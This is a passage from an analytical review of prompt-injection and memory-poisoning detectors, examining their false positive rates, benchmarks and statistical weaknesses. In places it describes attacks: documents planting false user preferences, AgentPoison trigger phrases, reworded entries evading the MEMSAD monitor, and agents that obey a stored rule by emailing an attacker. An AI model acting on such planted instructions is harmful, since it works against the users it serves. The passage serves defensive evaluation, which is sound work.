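A high false positive rate on NotInject is evidence of over-defense only if the rate on ordinary text is much lower. ProtectAI v2 is the clearest case, because it passes nearly all of PINT's harmless prompts but often flags harmless prompts that contain trigger words. Deepset's detector has a higher rate on NotInject, 94.7%, but that is weaker evidence of a problem with trigger words because it also flags most of PINT's harmless prompts. When Liu tested the same model on passages from software README files, it flagged every one,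 and he left it out of his comparison.

Li and Liu describe an accuracy just under 60% as close to random guessing. That comparison is misleading because the test set contains no attacks, so a detector can score well by flagging almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 has near-perfect accuracy on this set but catches only 28% of attacks on other data.

ProtectAI v2's false positive rate rises from 24% on prompts with one trigger word to 52% with two and 54% with three. The increase from two words to three is a difference of only two prompts. The increase from one to two is real, but trigger words may not be the only cause, because the subjects also change: 16 prompts in the one-word group are on technical subjects, compared with 41 in the three-word group. Another 84 of the 339 prompts are in a "multilingual" category, for which the paper gives no separate error rates.

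InjecGuard, now called PIGuard, is Li and Liu's detector, and they designed its training to reduce over-defense. They fed an early version every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around such tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences added to the training data. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, with no loss of detection. With 2,000 sentences it fell to 7.4%, but the share of attacks caught dropped from 77% to 71%.

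The average false positive rate on the other benign prompts fell much less, from 18.6% to 14.3%. GPT-4o-mini generated both the new training sentences and NotInject's, in the same one-, two- and three-word settings. Some of the improvement on NotInject could therefore come from the detector learning what GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences look like.

### Prompts from public corpora and prompts written for a test

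*PIDS-Bench* allows a more direct check because its 1,472 hard benign prompts come from two sources. Shire and Kim wrote 600 for the test, 75 in each of eight families such as security education, guardrail design and role-play. They took the other 872 from three public collections of chats and instructions, using a topic filter to select prompts about security, system prompts or model behaviour, whether or not any detector flagged them. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and disagreed on whether just one was benign, so wrong labels can't explain error rates of 30% or more.

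They tested seven detectors, using a threshold of 0.5 or, for models that output only a verdict, that verdict. They had trained the first three detectors in the table themselves.

| Detector | FPR, 872 prompts from public corpora | FPR, 600 prompts written for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
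| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa, the detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test split, flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts in that split but about a third of the hard prompts from public corpora. The best detector also depends on the source of the prompts, since ProtectAI v2 has the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts and Llama Guard has the lowest on the written ones.

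Shire and Kim warn that these are stress-test rates and do not predict the FPR in deployment, which depends on how much of the traffic concerns security. By the mixture formula, DeBERTa's overall FPR is 1.5% if 1% of benign prompts resemble the hard ones from public corpora and the rest resemble the ordinary test split. It rises to 4.3% if the hard share is 10%, and to 16% if it is 50%, which a help desk for security staff might see. These figures are probably slightly too low, because the benign text in the ordinary split consists of GPT-4o-mini paraphrases and templates, like the benign text in the training data.

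The figure of one third combines results from three collections. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M (real users' conversations with chatbots), 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. LMSYS has the most influence on the combined figure because it supplies 664 of the 872 prompts. With equal weight for each collection, the rate would be 20%. LMSYS is also the only one of the three that contributed nothing to the training data, even in paraphrase, which may be part of why DeBERTa flagged its prompts most often.

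False positive rates also vary with wording within a single collection. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that assign the model a persona, set up a fictional frame or tell it to run something, and 24.7% of the rest. People often use such phrasing for harmless reasons. A hand-written list of keywords and patterns had a similar weakness. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary test, where it caught only 3.5% of injections, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard benign prompts.

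Detectors can also wrongly flag text that has nothing to do with security. Shire and Kim ran the word-frequency detector on 250 benign texts from each of four specialised fields. It flagged none of the medical texts, 0.4% of the code, 1.2% of the financial texts and 25.2% of the legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT flagged almost the same share of the legal texts on average, but its rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across training runs. A law firm that relied on a general benign set would not learn of this problem.

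### Why a new threshold does not fix it

Raising the threshold may do little to reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim trained each detector five times from different random seeds and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. DeBERTa's five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but its FPR on the public prompts varied fairly little, averaging 32.8% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. It varied little because few prompts score near the middle. In one run, 62.8% of all the hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more.

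They then tried every threshold between 0 and 1, keeping only those with an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test. The lowest false positive rate on the public prompts was 0.226 for DeBERTa, 0.241 for word frequencies and 0.277 for DistilBERT. No training run of any detector got down to their target of 0.10, and even that would be lenient for a filter that blocks users.

"Lowest attainable" applies only under that condition on F1. Attacks make up slightly more than half of the ordinary test, so an operator who rarely sees attacks may prefer a different trade-off between false positives and missed attacks. DistilBERT's false positive rate on the full set of hard prompts can fall to 5% if the operator accepts catching 79% of attacks. Finding that threshold required the labels of the hard prompts, so an operator would need a similar labelled set to calibrate on.

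Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security-related language, similar in style to their written test prompts, and retrained. This helped with only one source of prompts.

| Detector | Hard benign prompts | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| | Public corpora | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| | Both together | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| DistilBERT | Written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
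| | Public corpora | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| | Both together | 47.0% | 23.6% |

The errors on the written prompts almost disappeared. On the public prompts, DeBERTa did not improve, and DistilBERT's seven-point gain could be chance variation across five training runs. Varying the number of examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. Over-defense halved in the combined row, but mostly because the new training taught the detectors to recognise one style of test prompt, so that row alone is misleading. Extra examples from public corpora might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try them.

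### Harmless output from an agent's tools

A detector that screens an agent's tool outputs mostly reads records, lists and confirmations, which look nothing like a user's prompt. Liu took benign examples of such outputs from two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without an attack or a language model and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. These outputs are benign by construction, so nobody had to judge them.

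For comparison, he sampled 7,504 passages of general text in roughly equal parts from README files, business emails and educational web pages. ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of the general text, 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs. The 3.8% is an average of three very different rates. His results and the two earlier studies together give eleven FPRs for ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold.

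| Benign text | FPR of ProtectAI v2 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| PINT | 2.8% | Li and Liu |
| Security-related prompts from public corpora | 8.3% | Shire and Kim |
| README files | 9.8% | Liu |
| Clean emails, tables and code from BIPIA | 12.6% | Liu |
| WildGuard | 24.8% | Li and Liu |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% | Liu |
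| Security-related prompts written for PIDS-Bench | 41.0% | Shire and Kim |
| NotInject | 43.4% | Li and Liu |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% | Liu |

The highest rate is over a hundred times the lowest and comes from text without any instructions, so the rate on a stress test full of trigger words is not a safe upper limit for other text. Training against over-defense brought PIGuard's FPR on NotInject down to 12.7%, but PIGuard still flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs.

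General text can also make a detector look too strict. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of it, but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's outputs and none of τ-bench's. An operator who judged Sentinel by emails and web pages would probably have rejected it, even though it almost never interrupts an agent. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged only 0.1%, 0.6% and 0.0% of Liu's three benign sets, but Shire and Kim found that it flagged 10.2% and 22.3% of their hard prompts. How much those false positives matter depends on how often the agent reads similar text.

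Detectors' ranking by FPR on one agent benchmark is some guide to their ranking on the other. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench), which is the share of detector pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 is full agreement and 0 is no relationship. For FPR on AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.67, meaning that about five pairs in six were in the same order. For the share of injections caught at 1% FPR it was 0.28, too low to distinguish from chance with fifteen detectors. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%.

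A detector's false-positive rate on tool outputs can vary widely between benchmarks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of outputs on AgentDojo and 4.8% on τ-bench, while Prismor flagged 6.5% and 46.2%. Liu calls false-positive behaviour on tool outputs a stable property of a detector, which is fair for the ranking of detectors but not for their rates. One agent benchmark can help an operator rule out the worst detectors, but the operator still has to measure the rate on their own tools.

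A false positive rate can also be misleading when the benign text resembles the detector's training data. PIGuard flagged only 0.2% of the clean material from BIPIA, but Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found exact copies of 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code. He looked only for exact copies, so the real overlap could be larger. The 0.2% is therefore PIGuard's false positive rate on the kind of text it was trained on, including some exact copies.

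### How much of it is formatting

The README passages that PIGuard flags are full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu stripped the markup, PIGuard's FPR on README files fell from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. AgentDojo's outputs come in YAML, a plain format of labelled fields. Keeping only the values cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% on his set of benign and injected outputs, and PIGuard still caught about 74% of the injections.

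The largest effect came from a label outside the text. Sheltron accepts a marker for the source of its input. With the marker for "other", it flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 85.6% of τ-bench's. With the marker for a tool result, it flagged 10.6% and 4.4% of the same outputs. A reported FPR is therefore incomplete without the exact form in which the detector received the text.

These changes take no extra effort and are worth making, but they don't fix a detector that ranks injections badly. With the labels removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at 1% FPR. For Sheltron, the more accurate marker lowered that figure from 30.3% to 20.1%.

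### How many tasks the false alarms stop

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its clean outputs. The table compares the share of tasks blocked with the share predicted by 1 − (1 − FPR)^k, which assumes that false positives on different outputs are independent. Here k is the average number of outputs per task, about 3.5 on AgentDojo and 2.3 on τ-bench.

| Detector | Benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
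|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v1 | τ-bench | 5.1% | 11% | 6.8% |
| Prismor | τ-bench | 46.2% | 76% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

The formula usually overestimates how many tasks are blocked, as it did for PIGuard. Uneven task lengths explain some of that, but not the gap between ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 1 on AgentDojo. Both screened the same outputs in the same tasks and flagged nearly the same share, yet ProtectAI v2 blocked 69.1% of tasks and Prompt Guard 1 blocked 53.6%, so Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks.

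ProtectAI v1's false alarms clustered in the same tasks more on τ-bench than on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo it flagged 12 outputs, judging by the percentages in 12 different tasks, so each false alarm stopped another task. On τ-bench, about 78 flagged outputs fell in about 46 tasks. An operator who wants the share of blocked tasks should count it directly, which takes no more work once the outputs have been collected.

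### What 585 benign outputs can support

Liu reports detection rates on AgentDojo with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of 585 benign outputs, so about six outputs determine each threshold. He chose the thresholds using the same outputs he tested on, which he acknowledges favours the detectors.

The real number is probably smaller still. To make this set, Liu planted three attacks in turn, replayed the same tool calls each time, and labelled an output benign if it matched the clean version exactly. An output that no attack touches is therefore identical in all three rounds, so the 585 benign outputs look like 195 distinct outputs counted three times. A second set with five attacks has 975 benign outputs, which is 195 × 5, and each of the four methods for which he reports both rates has the same FPR on the two sets. If so, about two distinct outputs determine the 1% threshold. Liu's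 confidence intervals are also likely to be too narrow, because he resamples the copies as if they were separate. Even so, the judge built on Llama, which caught 55.3% of injections, has an interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes this width to a few benign outputs with high scores.

The benign side of the set also omits the 144 clean outputs with a field that an attacker can write to, such as the description of a calendar event. These are the outputs that a detector is meant to screen, but the set includes them only in their injected form. PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the 195 clean outputs in the set but 29.5% of all 339, which means it flagged about 42% of the missing 144. A threshold that flags 1% of the 195 could well flag a larger share of the 144, so the detection figures at "1% FPR" may be too generous. The τ-bench test avoids both problems by using all 1,533 clean outputs as its benign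 side, which puts about 15 of them above a 1% threshold.

Comparing injected and clean runs was still a better way to label outputs than Liu's first attempt, which searched each output for the attack's text. YAML breaks long lines, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs benign. Each correct detection of that attack would have counted as a false positive.

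### A threshold that mostly held

A detector's threshold can still work when the benign text changes. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 participants tried to get injections past the defences of a simulated email assistant. They set each detector's threshold for an FPR below 5%, using 300 synthetic emails and a test set from earlier work. They then ran the detectors, with thresholds and prompts unchanged, on 1,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

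The Enron emails are a much harder test than the synthetic emails because they are longer, contain forwarded threads, signatures and quoted replies, and are full of colleagues' requests to send or forward things. They also predate language-model assistants, so none can contain an injection aimed at one.

| Detector | FPR on 1,000 Enron emails |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 4.0% |
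| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5.0% |
| Flagged by any of them | 10.0% |

TaskTracker is a probe that compares a language model's activations before and after the model reads the email. One version's rate of 5.7% is compatible with a true rate of 5%, since chance alone gives a range from about 4% to 7% with 1,000 emails. Each single detector therefore stayed near or below its limit, despite the move from short synthetic emails to real ones.

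A 5% limit, however, leaves room for a lot of drift. The judge raised no false alarms on the synthetic emails but flagged 5.0% of Enron's, which would have exceeded a 1% limit. The text classifier's false positive rate held steady, but in a later replay of the contest's first phase it caught the smallest share of attacks, 60% against the judge's 99%.

At least one of the four detectors flagged 10.0% of the benign emails, twice the target rate. The figure would be 14% if their errors were independent and 5.7% if they all erred on the same emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the measured rate too high for deployment without further calibration. To keep the combined rate within 5%, an operator can calibrate the combined decision directly on benign emails or limit each detector to a false positive rate of 1.25%. The second method works however the errors overlap, provided that each limit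 still holds on new emails.

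## What changes when the detector guards an agent's memory?

Injection detection is difficult in an agent's memory because a legitimate preference such as "always answer in metric units" is a standing instruction, as are many memory injections. Dash and colleagues list the wording typical of the most explicit memory attacks: verbs such as "remember" and "save", phrases such as "from now on", and statements about what the user prefers. Users choose the same words when they ask an assistant to remember something. Li and Liu constructed harmless sentences around suspicious words for NotInject, but such sentences accumulate in a memory store through normal use.

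Other poisoned memories contain no instruction. In an example from *Hidden in Memory*, a marketing page makes an assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The assistant might have stored exactly the same sentence if the user had really said so.

This limits any detector that scores only the stored text, because a sentence gets the same score whoever wrote it. If attackers' false preferences had the same distribution as users' true ones, their scores would too, so the TPR would equal the FPR at every threshold and the AUROC would be 0.5. Real detectors can do better because attackers want particular things (few would have a reason to plant a preference for metric units) and often use telltale wording to get their text stored. But to tell two identical sentences apart, a detector needs information about where each came from. According to Dash and colleagues, current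 agents have no robust way of tracking that.

### Screening at write, at retrieval or when the agent acts

A detector that runs when an agent writes to memory can screen either the document the agent is reading or the entry it is about to save, and the two can be quite different. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which an agent comes to write a memory: it obeys an explicit request to save something, follows a standing policy to keep whatever seems useful, summarises the conversation when its context fills up or the session ends, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. The agent stores the words of the request in the first case, but the model composes the entry in the other three, so a detector that screens those entries may find none of the attacker's wording.

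Rewriting can also protect a memory by accident. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, tested AgentPoison, an attack that tunes a planted entry and a trigger phrase so that queries containing the phrase retrieve the entry. A plain store of embedded texts returned a planted entry for every triggered query, but Mem0, a memory product in which a language model rewrites entries before storing them, never returned one.

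Some designs make it hard to screen memory writes during a conversation. *Hidden in Memory* describes external memory managers, separate processes that observe a conversation and decide afterwards what to keep. The assistant has already read the attacker's document by the time such a manager runs, so the check has to be part of the manager.

Even with the same threshold, a detector can have a different false positive rate when it checks memory entries at retrieval than when it checks them at writing. Each entry counts once at writing, but at retrieval it counts every time the agent fetches it, so the entries fetched most often affect the rate most.

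Attacks may also be much more common among retrieved entries than among stored ones. In Gowda's main test, the AgentPoison attacker added 5 entries to a store of 1,000, so about 0.5% of the store was poisoned. Every triggered query returned at least one poisoned entry among its five results, so at least 20% of those results were poisoned. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of about 29% on the stored entries and at least 95% on those results. The gain in precision is smaller for other attacks. Entries planted by MINJA, which needs only the ability to send queries, appeared in the results for 14% of the targeted queries.

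Some agents have no retrieval step for a detector to screen. Dash and colleagues studied two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw fetches memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is present whether or not the agent looks for it. On Hermes, 64.7% of successfully planted memories influenced a later session, compared with 17.4% on OpenClaw.

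The remaining option is to monitor what the agent does after it uses a memory. The monitor must distinguish an attacker's task from an ordinary one, but it does not have to decide whether a stored preference is genuine.

### Four prompt-injection defences against poisoned memories

Dash and colleagues tested whether existing defences against prompt injection also stop memory injection. They built a benchmark, MPBench, with six classes of attack hidden in material such as documents, emails and web pages, plus benign examples. They tested four defences as shipped, then retrained or adapted three of them to memory poisoning and tested those again. PIGuard is the small classifier trained to reduce over-defense, DataFilter and CommandSans are designed to remove injected instructions from text, and PromptArmor uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as a guard.

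The last column applies the precision formula to the published rates, assuming that 1% of inputs carry an attack.

| Defence | Version | TPR | FPR | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | As shipped | 38.3% | 0.3% | 54% |
| | Retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
| CommandSans | As shipped | 52.3% | 45.0% | 1.2% |
| | Adapted | 61.0% | 8.7% | 7% |
| PromptArmor | As shipped | 67.7% | 1.0% | 41% |
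| | Adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 19% |
| DataFilter | As shipped | 23.0% | 53.3% | 0.4% |

DataFilter flagged benign inputs more than twice as often as poisoned ones, so a flag from it is evidence that the input is benign. CommandSans as shipped was barely better than chance, but adaptation improved it by cutting its false positive rate to a fifth. PromptArmor was best as shipped and became worse on both measures after adaptation.

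PIGuard's retraining is harder to judge because the table has only one operating point for each version, so it doesn't show which version catches more attacks at the same FPR. Retraining raised the TPR by nine points and the FPR sixteenfold. Dash and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement with a small increase in false positives, but most operators would probably not accept that increase for nine more points of TPR.

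Retraining improved PIGuard's detection of some kinds of attack but not others. The researchers divide attacks into strong-signal ones, which contain explicit commands or suspicious repetition, and weak-signal ones, which look like ordinary facts or records. One weak-signal attack is a network guide that presents a bogus login page as normal procedure. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, while its detection of strong-signal attacks fell slightly, from 52% to 48%. Lowering the original model's threshold could not have caused that fall, because a lower threshold can only increase the number of attacks flagged.

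PromptArmor caught 84% of strong-signal attacks but only 42.5% of weak-signal ones, and adaptation barely changed the weak-signal rate. The overall TPRs of the three defences other than DataFilter are consistent with a test set containing three strong-signal attacks for every two weak-signal ones. PromptArmor's TPR is therefore likely to be well below its overall 67.7% for an operator who faces mostly plausible false facts.

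MPBench contains 2,997 benign examples, but the published FPRs were probably measured on only 300, since each corresponds to a whole number of flags out of 300. If so, PIGuard's 0.33% is a single false alarm, and the 95% upper bound on its FPR is about 1.6%. At that bound, its precision would be 20% instead of 54%. Even with 300 examples, the rise to 5.3%, or 16 flags, is too large to be chance.

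Dash and colleagues conclude that screening incoming text cannot catch attacks that look like legitimate content, and that defences should check what an agent is authorised to store and where that content came from. Their conclusion follows from the identical-sentence problem and fits the weak-signal results. But this is a proposal, and a check on sources would need its own test on benign requests, because users often ask an agent to remember things from documents that somebody else wrote.

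### MEMSAD: is a new memory too close to past queries?

Most anomaly scores treat text as suspicious if it lies far from known harmless text. Gowda does the reverse. An agent retrieves the memories whose embeddings are most similar to the current query, so an attacker has to place an entry close to the queries it targets. MEMSAD compares each new entry c with a history of recent queries q before the agent stores it:

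s(c) = ½ · max cos(c, q) + ½ · mean cos(c, q)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum catches an entry aimed at one query, and the mean catches an entry aimed at many. The detector rejects c if the score exceeds μ + κσ, where μ and σ come from a reference set of benign entries. The main experiments use κ = 2 and 50 reference entries.

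Gowda proves that, for the maximum alone, any small continuous change to an embedding that lowers the score also lowers the entry's similarity to the query, making retrieval less likely. The guarantee does not cover rewording, because text changes in discrete steps. In an adaptive test, 80% to 100% of reworded entries escaped detection without becoming harder to retrieve.

Benign entries can also score high, because a useful memory has to be close to the queries it helps to answer. A note of the user's address, for example, will match every question about that address. A high score is therefore a sign of relevance as well as a possible sign of attack. The reference set has to show how high relevant benign entries normally score, so the choice of queries is critical.

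### How the calibration queries change the result

MEMSAD caught none of the five AgentPoison entries when the history contained ordinary queries, but caught all five when the queries contained the attacker's trigger phrase. In a smaller test with 200 stored entries, lowering κ to 1 did not improve detection with ordinary queries, although the detector then flagged about 10% of benign entries.

The detector caught nothing, even though its AUROC with ordinary queries was 0.870. A threshold low enough to catch a typical AgentPoison entry would also flag roughly 13% of benign entries.

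The detector achieves the perfect result only when the history already contains triggered queries before it screens the planted entry. A detector that screens entries as they are written usually won't have seen such queries, because the attacker plants the entry first and relies on the trigger later. An operator who already knew the trigger phrase could search for it instead. The TPR of 0% with ordinary queries is a better guide to how the detector would perform against a first attack.

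The choice of queries affects false positives even more. Gowda calibrated MEMSAD on four sets of queries, with κ = 2 and 1,000 stored entries, and measured the share of benign entries above the resulting threshold.

| Queries used for calibration | FPR in the AgentPoison test | FPR in the MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain as the memories | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Half from the same domain | 37.0% | 37.0% |
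| Random | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Another domain | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The AUROC for MINJA was 0.914 in all four cases, so the ranking did not change and only the threshold moved. It probably moved because unrelated queries have low similarity to the reference entries, which lowers μ and puts the threshold below the scores that ordinary entries reach against real queries. A user who changes subject could cause the same mismatch, and so could one who changes language if that shifts the similarities. Gowda concludes that deployment requires representative queries, which an agent with a new user does not have.

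### How far a 0% false-positive rate reaches

In Gowda's main results, MEMSAD has an FPR of 0% on 1,000 benign entries, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.4%. The interval is arithmetically correct. Gowda ran 20 trials and sensibly did not pool them into a sample of 20,000, since rerunning the detector on the same store adds no new memories.

The 1,000 entries are synthetic and come from seven categories, including reminders, calendar events, user preferences and configuration settings. The 0.4% limit therefore applies to further entries from the same generator, not to what real users store. If entries share wording, the limit is too low even for entries from that generator. If the 1,000 entries carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the limit would be about 3%.

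The 0% also conflicts with the table above, which gives 9.0% and 13.8% for queries from the right domain at the same κ and store size. Gowda does not reconcile the two results. At the higher rates, the agent would lose about one legitimate memory in ten, so an operator should not plan on 0% until someone explains the difference.

A combined defence also has a reported FPR of 0%, which is more clearly an error. It rejects an entry if MEMSAD, a watermark check or a comparison with 16 fixed probe queries flags it. The comparison with probe queries alone has an FPR of 1.0%. A rule that rejects whatever any component flags cannot have a lower FPR than any of its components, so the combined FPR should be at least 1.0%.

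The detection rates come from very few attacks. In the main test, MEMSAD caught 40% of 10 MINJA entries, which is compatible with a true TPR anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A second table, with five entries, gives 80%. MEMSAD also caught 20% of 15 entries from a third attack, InjecMEM, which needs only one interaction with the agent.

A simulation with 20 agents sharing one memory shows how far poison can spread after such misses. The attacker planted five entries, and agents sometimes stored again what they had retrieved. With κ = 2, the poison reached every agent as quickly as it did with no defence. With κ = 1, it reached none, but that setting also flagged 10% of benign entries in the test with 200 memories.

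As a baseline, Gowda asked GPT-4o-mini whether each entry was legitimate, and it made no errors on 20 poisoned and 50 benign entries for each attack. With only 50 benign entries, the upper bound on the FPR is still 5.8%. The poisoned entries also contain command-style language, which Gowda says a reader of the text can match easily, so the perfect detection is unsurprising. PromptArmor's 42.5% on weak-signal attacks is a better indication of how a judge performs without such cues.

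### The claim that calibration needs about 1/ρ² samples

Gowda also derives how many benign entries are needed to set a threshold. The derivation assumes that benign and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Their separation is

ρ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

where μ₀ is the mean benign score and μ₁ the mean poisoned score. If the two classes are equally common and their errors equally costly, the best threshold lies midway between the means. Both error rates there equal Φ(−ρ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. No amount of calibration data can reduce this error, because it comes from the overlap of the scores.

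The sample size matters because the operator does not know μ₀. Suppose it could be either of two values that are ρσ/2 apart. The mean of N benign scores has a standard error of σ/√N, so the operator can tell the two values apart only if ρσ/2 is at least roughly as large as σ/√N, which requires N to be at least about 4/ρ². The threshold must be placed more exactly when the scores overlap than when they are widely separated.

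With the measured AUROCs, the formula gives a minimum of one benign entry for MINJA (ρ = 1.93) and three for InjecMEM (ρ = 1.27). Gowda presents these as sample sizes for reliable detection, defined as an FPR and a miss rate that add up to at most 5%. No sample size can achieve that at ρ = 1.93, where even the best threshold has an FPR and a miss rate of about 17% each, or 33% in total. The target requires a ρ of at least 3.92, and only AgentPoison with triggered queries reaches that among the attacks in the table. MEMSAD's threshold also requires an estimate of σ, which cannot be calculated from a single entry.

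The proof that MEMSAD nearly achieves the minimum has another weakness. The lower bound is for the threshold midway between the two means, but the matching result is for the threshold μ₀ + κσ. The two are equal only if ρ = 2κ, which means ρ = 4 at the setting used. One cannot check this from benign entries alone, because they contain no information about μ₁.

ρ is the wrong quantity for an operator who cares about false alarms. If benign scores are normally distributed, κ = 2 and there are 50 reference entries, the estimated threshold has a standard error of about 0.25σ. It therefore falls between roughly 1.5σ and 2.5σ above the mean 95% of the time, which corresponds to FPRs of 6.4% and 0.7%. This FPR range is the same however well separated the attack is, and showing that the FPR is below 1% still takes at least 299 independent benign entries.

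The assumption that benign scores are normally distributed does not fit Gowda's own data either. With κ = 2, a normal distribution would put about 23 of 1,000 benign entries above the threshold, but the main test found none. The benign scores in that store must have had an unusually short upper tail, and the method does not ensure that scores for a real user's memories will have one too.

### Activation probes for memory injection

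*Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about the user, which lies dormant until a later conversation. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. When an assistant later retrieved the memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. A defence therefore cannot rely on the assistant to ignore attacks that the detector misses.

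The paper's activation probes exceed an AUROC of 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. Under the same normal model, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to ρ = 2.33, so the mean attack score is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. The threshold for a 1% FPR is at the same point, so a probe with this AUROC would catch half of the attacks. Real scores may not be normal, and the TPR at 1% FPR could be much higher or lower.

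The way the researchers made the attacks may also help a probe detect them. They searched for one reusable template that could carry many different false memories, then combined it with 700 pairs of documents and goals from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, code, patents and legal filings. That variety is a good test of whether the attack works in different documents. But injected documents built from one template share its wording, so a probe may learn to recognise the template instead of the attempt to plant a memory. According to the paper, some defences reduce injection but remain brittle across models and against attackers who adapt.

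The multilingual part of the study has ten documents in each of 20 languages, with the attack text left in English. Ten documents are enough to reveal a complete failure in a language but too few to establish an FPR. If a detector flagged none of ten benign documents, the upper bound on its FPR would still be 26%. Because the attack is in English, a detector could also catch it by detecting the change of language, which would not work on an attack written in the document's own language.

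### A monitor of the agent's actions, and its withdrawal

Leong (2026) tried to detect poisoned memories from the log of an agent's tool calls in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. In the attack, a document makes the agent store a rule about where to send information. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and emails the attacker. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, the agent has to fetch it before it can send the email. The simplest version of the detector therefore flags any session in which the agent recalls a memory before it sends an email.

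The first evaluation used 2,520 sessions with nine models. The attack succeeded in 1,919 of them, and the rule flagged 1,879 of those, a TPR of 97.9%. It also flagged 40 of the other 601, an FPR of 6.7%. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) using 19 features from the log reached an AUROC of 0.990.

Those 601 sessions were poisoned sessions in which a defence had blocked the attack or the agent had refused, and 561 of them lacked the sequence that triggers the rule. The 6.7% therefore measures how often the rule flags a failed attack, not how often it flags sessions of users with clean memories, who make up nearly all of a real operator's traffic.

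Leong then ran a benign test with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, in which agents used their memory for ordinary work. The FPR was between 24.7% and 57.6%. An agent that looks up a colleague's address in its memory and then emails a report makes the same sequence of calls as an agent under attack. The rule flags every benign session with that sequence, so its FPR is the share of benign sessions in which the agent consults its memory before sending. That share depends on the task and the agent's habits. In two smaller tests, it was 33 of 40 sessions and 60 of 60.

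If 1% of sessions are attacks, the detector's precision is between 1.7% and 3.85%. I calculated this range from the TPR of 97.9% and the highest and lowest FPRs in the benign test. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the lowest FPR gives a precision of 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for every real attack.

A new threshold would not help, because two identical logs always get the same score. Leong tried adding information about the recipient. In a test, a rule that flagged external recipients flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails. A rule that required both an external recipient and a memory lookup still flagged 45%. Businesses routinely write to people outside the company, so the combination is common in harmless work.

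The current version of the paper withdraws the earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter before a recipient check. Leong now describes the sequence as a precondition for the attack, not a sign of malice. This version also withdraws a test on newer commercial models, which had a recall of 90.1% and a false positive rate of 23.0%, because no released script or file can reproduce the figures.

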